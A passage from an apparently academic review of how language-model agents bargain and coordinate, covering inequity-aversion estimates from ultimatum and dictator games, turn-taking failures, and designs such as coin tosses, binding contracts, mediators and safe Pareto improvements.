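These concessions came from long experience with the same partners. In the most relevant test for agents that meet strangers, Köster and colleagues trained 12 agents and drew the 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the balance of tastes kept changing. The agents slowly learned one convention over many episodes and kept to it whoever was playing, instead of learning to see which colour had the most support and switch to it. An agent like this would bring its old convention to a new partner, just as the separately trained agents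 in the concert game did.

Language models can develop conventions within a single series of interactions, without further training, but they don't always agree on one. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), populations of language-model agents usually narrowed their conventions to three or fewer within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had settled on a single one after 400. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that models formed conventions with other models but not with people, possibly because the models shared an architecture, training data and a prompt, and so interpreted each other's messages in the same way. If so, their success is closer to self-play than to an encounter between agents that two companies trained separately.

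## Fairness and agreement among language-model agents

Any aversion a language model has to unequal payoffs comes from the human writing it was trained on or from its developer's further training, not from explicitly programmed envy and guilt terms. Researchers can only infer this aversion from the model's choices, usually by describing a game in a prompt and having the model reply with a move.

### Generous offers and low demands

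In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to models' play in the ultimatum game. They had each model propose divisions of sums from $2 to $10 and respond to offers, with 100 trials per setting. Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, passed a check that they could calculate the payoffs. Their average offers ranged from 46% to 62% of the money. Most accepted lower offers than people do, though Llama 2 13B refused every offer. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models' guilt parameter (β) was generally higher than people's and their envy parameter (α) lower.

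The conclusion about envy follows from the low offers the models accepted. The conclusion about guilt is much weaker, because Ross and colleagues calculated β as 1 minus the share offered. A model that offers half gets a β of 0.5 and one that offers nothing gets a β of 1, so the least generous proposer gets the highest guilt score.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had used a similar formula for a different game, in which a person chooses either 20 for themselves and nothing for the other player, or a smaller amount *x* for each. Someone who is indifferent between the two has a β of 1 − *x*/20. The formula makes sense there but not for ultimatum offers, because a proposer might also offer half simply to avoid rejection.

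The weights in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, November 2025) have similar problems. The study tested Gemma-7B, a small Google model, and estimated an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54. That β is what the formula gives for an offer of 46%. The α is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's human average. A responder with that α would refuse any share below about 24%, but Gemma accepted almost every positive offer.

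Accepting $1 out of $10 implies an α of at most 0.125. The small sums may explain the discrepancy, since accepting $1 out of $3 allows an α as high as 1, and averaging over such sums could inflate the estimate. The offers Gemma accepted are better evidence than the fitted weight.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with human data in the first half of 2025. One task was the dictator game, which rules out fear of rejection as a motive for generosity because one player divides the money and the other can't refuse. GPT-4o gave away exactly half of its $100 in all 100 trials. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in every trial. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, these choices imply a β of at least 0.5 and an α of no more than about 0.01.

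The other models were less consistent. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more than people did in the dictator game, and every model except DeepSeek accepted less than people did as responders. But in a public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less.

GPT-4o's choices don't prove that it dislikes inequality. An agent that maximizes the lowest payoff would also give away half, and would also accept $1 because refusing would leave both players with nothing. Someone negotiating with GPT-4o can treat the two motives alike, since neither leads it to refuse an unequal deal.

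Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies comparing models with people and found the same general pattern in bargaining. The models made more equal offers than people and rejected fewer unfair ones.

Not all newer models fit this description. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

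Affonso also used the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim part of a sum at the same time. Each player receives their claim if the two claims add up to no more than the sum, and otherwise both get nothing. Anthropic's models claimed 32% to 41% of the sum, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. Two agents with claims in the 32% to 41% range will always agree, but they leave 18% to 36% of the sum unclaimed.

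### What low envy does to a negotiation

Two agents with almost no envy won't deadlock by refusing an unequal deal, but they can still fail to agree because they face the same bargaining problem as two selfish players.

Low envy also makes an agent easy to exploit. Suppose an agent offers half as a proposer and accepts $1 out of $100 as a responder. It plays the ultimatum game once in each role against a selfish partner that knows this. The agent gets $50 as proposer and $1 as responder, a total of $51, while its partner gets $149. If the agent had the average human α, it would reject any offer below $24 and end up with about $74. Two of the generous agents playing each other would each get $100 over the two games.

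A negotiator usually has to guess the least that another person would accept. If the other side's agent runs on a publicly available model, the negotiator can estimate this by running the same game a hundred times beforehand, as Wang and colleagues did. A company may want its agent to accept a bad deal when the only alternative is no deal, but it doesn't want the other side to find that out.

### How much the prompt and the model matter

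The prompt can change what an agent accepts. Wang and colleagues gave their four models personas that differed in age, gender, education, ethnicity or occupation. A persona significantly changed a model's average choice in 36% of comparisons overall and in 52% of those where the model was the responder in the ultimatum game. Having the models choose from a list of options instead of naming any number changed the average choice in 55% of comparisons. An agent's lowest acceptable offer under one prompt may therefore not hold under another. But Gemma's lowest acceptable offer was about $1.50 whether Corazzini and colleagues had it play as a man or a woman.

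The choice of model can matter even more. Across ten games about cooperation, Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Between generations, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its negotiating agent could therefore get one that behaves quite differently.

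The comparison between the two extremes is less reliable than the trends within each company. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against simple programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination. GPT-5 Nano and the other smaller models also played each other, with five trials for each combination.

A model's cooperation rate doesn't predict how hard it will bargain. Affonso found that models claimed between 32% and 51% of the total in bargaining games, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere. Claiming 51% instead of 49% could matter a great deal, because two agents that both claim 51% exceed the total and get nothing.

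All the models in these experiments are older than the leading models of December 2026. Since one generation can differ so much from the next, the results are a weak guide to how the newest models would bargain.

### Taking turns

Agents that will accept either of two outcomes can share the benefits by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to do this. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired it with a simple program that alternated between the two options in Bach or Stravinsky for ten rounds, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two matched only every other round. With payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), this would earn GPT-4 a total of 15, while following the program's pattern would earn it 25.

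GPT-4 could apparently predict the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When they had it make a prediction before each of its own choices, it started alternating in the sixth round. The failure is therefore hard to explain as selfishness, because GPT-4 was lowering its own score by not acting on what it could predict. Not alternating would have helped it only against a partner that eventually gave in, which this program never did.

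*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, February 2025) tested four models by having two copies of each play ten rounds without exchanging messages. When the copies matched, one earned 10 and the other 7, and the choice they matched on determined which copy earned more. All four models matched more often as the game went on. By the end, the copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost every time, while the copies of Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to. When the prompt gave the agents a selfish personality, they matched much less often and earned less.

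These results don't show whether the agents took turns. Buscemi and colleagues recorded how often two copies matched, so a pair that always chose player 1's favourite would score as well as a pair that alternated.

Affonso's coordination scores have the same limitation. They ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models, a much narrower range than the cooperation scores. But the scores combine six games, including some where both players want the same outcome and one, matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. A model could average well on these games without ever taking turns.

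### Why equal payoffs are a poor measure of fairness

Equal payoffs don't necessarily indicate turn-taking, because players in a symmetric game can also get equal payoffs by failing in the same way. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what happens if two agents choose independently and cooperate equally often.

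| How often each agent cooperates | Average payoff per round | Average gap per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% of the time | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Always | 3.00 | 0.00 |

If fairness means a small gap in earnings, two agents that never cooperate are as fair as two that always do, and fairer than two that usually cooperate. An agent that cooperated as rarely as GPT-5 Nano would look almost perfectly fair when playing a copy of itself. The selfish agents in Wei and colleagues' version of Harvest had nearly equal earnings for a similar reason.

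The problem is worse in Bach or Stravinsky. If both players insist on their favourite, they get nothing in every round and their payoffs are exactly equal. If they alternate between (3, 2) and (2, 3), their payoffs differ by 1 in every round. Deadlock would therefore score as fairer than turn-taking on a measure that compares payoffs round by round. Comparing total payoffs removes the gap under turn-taking, but deadlock still gets a perfect score.

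In a symmetric game, equal payoffs mainly show that the players behaved alike, which is unsurprising when they are copies of the same model. To test whether a model prefers equality, researchers need to give it choices in which equality lowers its own payoff, such as the dictator game or a choice between 4 for itself and 1 for the other player, or 2 for each.

The worse-off player's payoff is a better measure of whether two agents reached a good agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. Over ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the lower total is 0 if each player insists on their own preferred concert, 20 if they always go to one player's preferred concert, and 25 if they take turns.

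### Cooperation that stops when the stakes differ

An agent that cooperates in a symmetric game may not do so when its partner has less to gain. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, published in April, tested this with Gemini Pro agents. Each agent chose a quantity to produce and earned

profit = own quantity × (own valuation − total quantity).

When one agent produces more, it reduces the other's profit. If both have a valuation of 15, in the selfish equilibrium each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28. Two Gemini agents started at 5. One cut its production, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When the researchers made an agent's partner overproduce, the agent produced more in response, then went back to 3.75 after the partner cut back.

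The agents' written reasoning often appealed to fairness, which in practice meant producing about as much as the other agent. They couldn't see each other's valuations, so each assumed the other's matched its own. Yao, Chen and Zhang then made the valuations differ. The agents still behaved as if they were equals when the difference was small, but when it was large they stopped matching each other's production and played selfishly, with an abrupt switch between the two behaviors.

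The profit formula suggests why an agent with the higher valuation would stop matching. Suppose the valuations are 15 and 12.

| What the agents do | Quantities | Profit of agent 1 (valuation 15) | Profit of agent 2 (valuation 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play selfishly | 6 and 3 | 36 | 9 |
| Produce equal amounts | 3.5 and 3.5 | 28 | 17.5 |
| Accept an unequal deal | 5 and 2 | 40 | 10 |

Agent 1 earns less by matching agent 2's quantity than it would if both played selfishly. This holds for any equal quantities, not just 3.5, once agent 2's valuation is more than about 6% below agent 1's. Both agents would still gain from the unequal deal, but they will miss it and play selfishly if equal production is the only kind of cooperation they consider.

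Yao, Chen and Zhang explain the switch in a similar way. In their model of the agents' reasoning, an agent incurs a penalty for producing a different amount from its partner, and the penalty disappears when matching becomes too costly. This penalty depends on the difference in what the agents produce, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt function uses the difference in what they earn. In the example, the agents' profits differ by 10.5 when they produce equal amounts.

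The prompt may have encouraged some of this behaviour. In a second game, in which agents bid for a shared resource, the researchers explained in the prompt that everyone would benefit from lower bids and told the agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Agents told to maximize only their immediate profit played the selfish equilibrium.

### Dividing things without talking

When agents can't talk, a cue in the situation can help them divide things. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game similar to the disc experiment that Isoni and colleagues ran with people. Two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they both chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

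The researchers paired two OpenAI models with the recorded choices of university students. The table gives average payoffs when the prompt only described the game.

| Model | Model's payoff | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but the students paired with it earned 70% more. It behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to whoever sits closer. Players who follow this rule have little to argue about and don't have to decide whose gains matter more. When prompted to be greedy, the larger model earned slightly less, 27.3.

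More reasoning didn't consistently help either player. Aharon and colleagues found the same in simpler games, where two players only had to pick the same answer from a list. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then made an arbitrary choice, such as the first option, even though the list was in random order.

The students' choices in the disc game were recorded, so the game doesn't show how two models would perform together. In the simpler games, models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group did, because their answers varied less. This is expected when the only task is to choose alike, but choosing alike can be a disadvantage when two agents compete for the same resources.

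### Negotiating over shared resources

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (May 2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested models that could talk before they acted. Two agents share a stock of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need them. One project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, the agents can send up to five messages each and then decide separately what to buy. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round.

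The researchers varied how much the agents' goals conflicted. When the conflict was strong, the most two agents could earn together was about half the total they could have earned if each had the stock to itself. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information.

Under strong conflict, exchanging messages raised the joint reward for pairs of the same model from 18% to 63% of the best possible. Even with messages, the pairs found the best joint plan in only a third of rounds.

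The two agents sometimes settled for an equal split that served neither well, which Yao, Zou and Hawkins call "perfunctory fairness". Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled for such splits most often and GPT-5 Mini least often.

Perfunctory fairness is probably not inequity aversion. The agents divided materials equally, but their projects differed, so equal materials could still lead to unequal rewards. When the researchers showed GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects from the start, the rate of perfunctory fairness fell from 5% to 1.7%. The agents had apparently been splitting materials equally to avoid having to find out what the other needed.

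Knowing each other's projects didn't help the agents find the best joint plan more often, though. They found it in 50% of rounds, down from 53%. They also became more likely to repeat a plan they could have improved.

The agents seldom took turns either. Even when the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16% of the time, and the lead alternated across all four rounds in about 2% of cases. The researchers had designed the tasks so that the best joint plan could favour either agent, which made turn-taking a natural solution. However, agents didn't learn each other's rewards unless they chose to share them, so they may not have known whose turn it was.

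Agents sometimes agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it. In a language model's classification of the transcripts, this happened in 42% of the rounds where agents asked for too much. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out its purchases from scratch. In others, it switched to a plan that would have paid it more. The classifications agreed only moderately with human judgements, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

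### Why mixed pairs sometimes did better

Under strong conflict, Yao, Zou and Hawkins found that two of their three pairs of models from different companies did better than two copies of the same model. One would expect the opposite if separately trained agents have incompatible habits. Joint efficiency in the table is the pair's combined reward as a share of the best possible.

| Pair | Joint efficiency | Rounds lost by asking for too much | Rounds with the best joint plan |
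|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini did much better together than either did with a copy of itself, but they found the best joint plan less often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The mixed pair did better because it had fewer rounds in which the agents asked for too much and got nothing. With those rounds excluded, its efficiency was about 89%, compared with 88% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini and 91% for two copies of Sonnet.

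When the goals conflicted only moderately, not every mixed pair had this advantage. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini still did, with an efficiency of 89.7%, but GPT-5 Mini reached only 77.4% with Qwen, compared with 85.6% when paired with itself.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins suggest that differences in behaviour helped the agents coordinate, and one such difference is how readily they gave way. When a partner explicitly proposed who should take what, Sonnet accepted 44% of the time, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%. An insistent agent and an accommodating one are less likely to claim the same resources than two insistent ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of Sonnet, the most accommodating model, made excessive requests more often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

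If one agent avoids conflict by giving way, its owner may get a smaller share of the reward. Joint efficiency adds the two agents' rewards, so a pair can score well even if one agent gets most of the benefit. A company choosing a model to negotiate for it would want to know how much its own agent earned.

These results are compatible with the failures in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, where separately trained agents got nothing when they followed different welfare functions. Nobody had given Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini conflicting fairness rules, and both had learned from large amounts of human writing, so their standards for a reasonable split were probably similar. They could also discuss their plans, which the reinforcement learners couldn't.

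The comparison with same-model pairs also means something different for language models than for reinforcement learners trained in self-play. Two copies of Sonnet share the same habits but have presumably never practised this game with each other, so they have no jointly learned convention to lose when one is paired with a different model. A mixed pair can still fail badly if its members have learned incompatible conventions, like the two copies of GPT-3.5 that Hammond and colleagues trained on different driving customs.

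## Ways to design agents that can agree despite unequal outcomes

A company that sends an AI agent to negotiate has to decide whether the agent should ever refuse a deal because the other side gets more. Refusing will sometimes leave the company with nothing, but an agent that never refuses will sometimes accept very little.

### Refusing a deal on someone else's behalf

An agent that refuses an unequal deal loses its owner's money. In the asymmetric concert game, player 2 gets 1 if both players go to Bach and nothing if they mismatch. If player 2 is an agent whose owner cares only about their own payoff, turning down the 1 out of envy wastes the owner's money. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, argue that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first, which rules out giving the person's money away to do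 good. By the same argument, the agent shouldn't lose that money for the sake of fairness unless the owner also dislikes unequal deals.

The argument for designing agents that refuse very unequal offers is that the other side will offer more. Suppose player 1 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which both go to Bach and a binding payment divides the total of 5. If player 2 refuses, they choose concerts independently at random, which is worth 1.33 to player 1 and 0.67 to player 2. A selfish player 2 accepts anything above 0.67, so player 1 keeps almost 4.33. With the average human α of 0.467, player 2 would refuse anything below about 1.39, so player 1 would offer that much if it knew this. Player 2's owner would then get about twice as much as with a selfish agent, a benefit even to an owner who doesn't care about inequality.

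*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves a general version of the selfish result. When one agent proposes a binding contract and the others can only accept or veto it, the proposer takes the whole gain and leaves the others exactly as well off as without a contract.

A threshold protects its owner only if the other side knows about it before making an offer. Otherwise, the owner just loses deals. Even a known threshold fails if the other side has an incompatible one, as with Schelling's house buyer and seller. Without payments, player 2 loses 1 by refusing Bach if player 1 doesn't give way and gains 1 if player 1 does, so refusing is worthwhile only if player 1 is more likely than not to give way.

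The best argument for giving an agent a real dislike of inequality is that it will then refuse unequal offers even when it gains nothing by refusing, which makes its threat to refuse more credible. An owner could instead have the agent refuse only when refusing might change the offer, but that threat is weak because the agent drops it whenever carrying it out would be pointless.

As a compromise, an agent can refuse unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose Anna's agent claims €16 of the €20 and offers Ben's agent €4, while Ben's agent considers €10 each fair. If Ben's agent accepts with a probability of 60%, Anna can expect €9.60, slightly less than an equal split would give her. Ben's agent could accept an offer of €8 with a probability of 80% to the same effect. Anna's agent then gains nothing by asking for too much, and small disagreements seldom prevent a deal. Large disagreements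 are still costly, because two agents that sincerely differ this much would lose the whole €20 four times in ten.

### Tossing a public coin

To choose between the two concerts by coin toss, the agents need to know the two candidate outcomes and see the same result, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) notes that any public lottery between the two matching outcomes is an equilibrium in this kind of game. A selfish player has no reason to ignore the result, because doing so means attending a concert alone, although an envious player who lost the toss might prefer that.

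The agents have to trust the coin. Usually, a trusted third party makes the draw using odds that everyone knows. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) illustrates this with a traffic light. Two agents can also flip a coin without a third party. Each secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends the other a sealed version. Both then unseal their numbers, and the coin is heads if they match. The agent who unseals second already knows the result and could quit, so the rules should count a failure to unseal as a loss.

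Overconfidence can prevent the agents from agreeing to a coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that if each player expects the other to give way, neither sees a fair coin as an improvement. In the concert game, the coin gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3, while insisting on Bach gives 4 if player 2 gives way. Player 1 rejects the coin if it thinks player 2 will give way more than three quarters of the time. Player 2 has the same threshold, because the coin gives it an expected payoff of 1.5, while insisting gives 2 if player 1 gives way. Either player may also pretend to be this confident to get a better deal.

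The agents can also negotiate the coin's odds. A utilitarian wants it to land on Bach every time, while an egalitarian wants it never to land on Bach. Even odds may stand out enough for both to accept them, but an agent with strong views about fairness has no particular reason to do so.

### Payments and binding contracts

With side payments, the players can share the larger total at Bach. A payment of 1.5 from player 1 to player 2 gives each 2.5, and any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than at Stravinsky. But player 1 will pay only if it doubts it could get Bach for free.

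To find such a payment, the agents need to know what each outcome is worth to both of them, and each has a reason to lie. Suppose they agree to equalize their reported payoffs:

| What they report for Bach | Payment | True result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (both honest) | 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3 and 1 (player 1 understates) | 1 | 3, 2 |
| 4 and 0 (player 2 understates) | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 and 0 (both understate) | No deal | 2, 2 at Stravinsky |

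Each agent gains by understating its payoff from Bach by 1 if the other is honest. If both understate, Bach appears to be worth only 3 in total, less than the 4 they would get at Stravinsky, so they give up a deal that would have benefited both.

Payments also fail if too little of their value reaches the recipient. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that is worth less to anyone else because its owner is emotionally attached to it. In the concert game, player 1 can give up at most 2, and player 2 needs to gain at least 1, for both to do at least as well as they would at Stravinsky. A payment can therefore make both better off only if more than half of what player 1 gives up reaches player 2.

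The agents also have to trust that someone will enforce the payment, because player 1 would rather keep the money once the concert is over. Christoffersen and colleagues study contracts that automatically transfer reward between learning agents under conditions they agreed on in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Under a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the cooperator, both get −1.5 if only one defects. Each then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

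In more complex games, including Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with contracts earned at least as much in total as a single controller running all of them, except in Harvest with two agents. The proof that contracts maximize the total assumes only one proposer. If two agents can make proposals, one may use its proposal to strengthen its position before the other proposes. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make the results fairer, but acknowledge that this could reduce the total.

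Contracts also work fairly well for language models. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas and scored them on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7% without help, 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 80% with contracts. But the gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. All four games have one obvious way to cooperate, so they don't test whether agents can agree when each prefers a different solution.

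Wyse and colleagues tested agents with unequal bargaining positions. Two copies of a model cross a board, giving up a coloured chip for each square. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs its help. By the study's formula, the independent player scores 70 alone, half of the 140 the pair can score together, so an equal split gives it no reason to help. Without contracts, no model reached an outcome on these boards that left both players better off than playing alone.

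The terms allowed in a contract affected how equal it was. When the agents could promise each other points, only one player received any in 39% of cases on the unequal boards. When they could promise only to pay for each other's moves, they promised equal numbers of squares in 49% of cases. These contracts raised the dependent player's average score by 68%, while the independent player's hardly changed. Independent players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from points contracts, although they may have made such offers mainly when already in a strong position.

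The form of the contract mattered too. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time when the contract was in code, 61% without a contract, and 46% when the contract was an ordinary conversation that another model interpreted. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with a conversational contract made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. The models were small or old by current standards, and most played each board only once.

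### Letting a mediator choose

A mediator can choose an outcome for both agents by a rule they have accepted, such as Nash's. Another is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could get. Both rules select a fair coin toss in the concert game. The toss satisfies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because each agent expects three quarters of their best payoff.

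Agents don't have to trust each other if a mediator proposes only equilibria, because no agent gains by being the only one to deviate. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) study two travellers who can save time by passing certain points together. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and give an efficient method for finding every one worth considering, so that a bargaining rule can select among them. The method requires the full map, all the travel times and both destinations.

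Most bargaining rules also require a measure of how much each agent values every outcome. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on these numbers. For example, two agents must choose a point *x* between 0 and 1. Agent 1 wants 0 and has a loss of *x*², while agent 2 wants 1 and has a loss of (1 − *x*)². Each has a loss of 1 if they fail to agree. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule select the midpoint. If agent 1 reports a loss of *x*⁴ instead, it still ranks the points in the same order, but Nash's rule selects about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule about 0.62. If it reports a loss of *x*, they select about 0.42 and 0.38. Agent 1 can therefore get a better result by exaggerating how much it minds small departures from 0.

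Gupta and colleagues propose a method that doesn't compare utilities. The mediator knows only each agent's favourite point and the direction in which it would most like to move from the current proposal. At each step, the proposal moves according to

x ← x + s · Σᵢ (distance from x to agent i's favourite) · (agent i's preferred direction),

where *s* is the step size. The agent that is further from its favourite pulls harder, so in the example the proposal settles at the midpoint whichever of the three costs agent 1 reports. Applied to the odds of a coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky, the same method leads to even odds.

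Agents can still manipulate this method by lying about their favourites. If agent 1's true favourite is 0.2 and agent 2's is 0.8, the method selects 0.5, but agent 1 can move the result to 0.4 by claiming to want 0. The mediator must also decide how to measure distance. In a contract with a price and a delivery date, the mediator must choose how many euros count as much as one day, and this choice affects who concedes more.

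A bargaining rule may also fail to give an answer. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, points out that Nash's rule is undefined when no division of indivisible items gives both sides their minimum. The rule also doesn't limit how unequal the outcome can be, so a very envious agent might reject the outcome.

Learned mediators don't have to search every possible division, but they are still unreliable in real negotiations. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained a model to recommend divisions close to the Nash bargaining solution. It achieved 99% of the benchmark on artificial data, but only 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. Every recommendation gave both sides at least their minimum.

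### Improving the game without predicting the outcome

Coin flips and payments both work less well when the agents disagree about what would happen without a deal. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing the game so that no player does worse than they would have in the original, whatever its outcome would have been.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method, each player writes down a move that has no effect by itself. The players commit in advance to what they will actually do for each combination of written moves, which creates a new game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people will play this game the same way as the original if its payoffs preserve the original's strategic structure.

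By their theorems, the asymmetric concert game has no such improvement without payments, because both concerts are already efficient. With payments, the largest improvement is this:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Go to Bach |
| Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Go to Bach, and player 1 pays 1 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Go to Bach 40% of the time, and player 2 pays 1 when they do |

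Player 1 gets the entire benefit. A selfish player 2 has no reason to object, since its own payoffs stay the same. But an envious player 2 is worse off, because it is now behind in two situations where the players used to be equal. Inequity aversion can therefore block even an improvement designed to be acceptable to everyone.

In another version, the players share the benefit by selling it to an outsider. They commit to going to Bach every time and to paying each other so that they end up with the payoffs their written choices would have given in the original game. This leaves a surplus of 1 if both write Stravinsky and 5 if they write different concerts. Before playing, they sell the right to this surplus and split the price. If the buyer expects them to choose at random as in the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 3, so each player gains 1.5 whatever happens. The gap between them doesn't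 change, so an envious player has no reason to object. But the buyer must not be able to influence the players, because it profits when they disagree.

Preserving the structure matters because a simple safety net can encourage agents to hold out. Suppose the players agree that a mismatch gives one of them 1 and the other 0.5, instead of nothing. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, they mismatch 62.5% of the time, up from 56%. Both still earn more on average, but the extra mismatches offset part of the gain. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate in a similar way, replacing a failed outcome with one that is better for both.

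*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the assumption that agents play equivalent games alike. This is doubtful for people. In Parravano and Poulsen's study, students playing games with equal payoffs coordinated best when the stakes were highest, even though scaling up every payoff doesn't change a game's structure. The assumption is also doubtful for language models, whose choices can change with the wording of a prompt. A designer could program agents to treat equivalent games alike, but the other side would need a way to check that they do.

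### Agreeing on how to choose

Agents that disagree about the outcome may still agree on a procedure for choosing one. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, then voted for every proposal it approved of. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But the models were only choosing how to reach an outcome that was good for all of them. Two players voting between a rule that selects Bach and a rule that selects Stravinsky would have the same disagreement as in the concert game.

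Payments can make the dispute larger. In the take-it-or-leave-it game with payments, player 1 gets about 4.33 as proposer and 1.33 as responder, while player 2 gets 3.67 or 0.67. The right to propose is therefore worth 3 to each player, whereas going to their favourite concert instead of the other one is worth only 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Tossing a coin for the right to propose would give them averages of 2.83 and 2.17, more than each gets from Stravinsky, but they would first have to agree to the toss.

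Sauerberg and Oesterheld face the same difficulty, because a game often has several safe improvements that favour different players. In their tests on random games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but harder to agree on.

Agents can agree on a procedure more easily before they know whom it will favour. If each is equally likely to be player 1 or player 2, a selfish agent expects a payoff of 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, so two selfish agents both choose Bach. A company that both buys and sells might accept a general rule for this reason, but a company that only sells already knows its role, so the reason doesn't apply to it.

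Inequity aversion can bring the conflict back even when no agent knows its role. An agent that doesn't know its role values Bach at 2.5 − 1.5(α + β), the same as turn-taking judged round by round, and prefers Stravinsky once α + β exceeds 1/3. An agent with the average human weights would therefore choose Stravinsky and a selfish agent would choose Bach, though neither would be favouring its own position.

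Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which more than 150 organizations have adopted, specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages but not what makes a negotiation fair or efficient. They added a fixed order for offers and software that checks each message against the rules. With these additions, two models each reached agreement in all 30 trials, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation.

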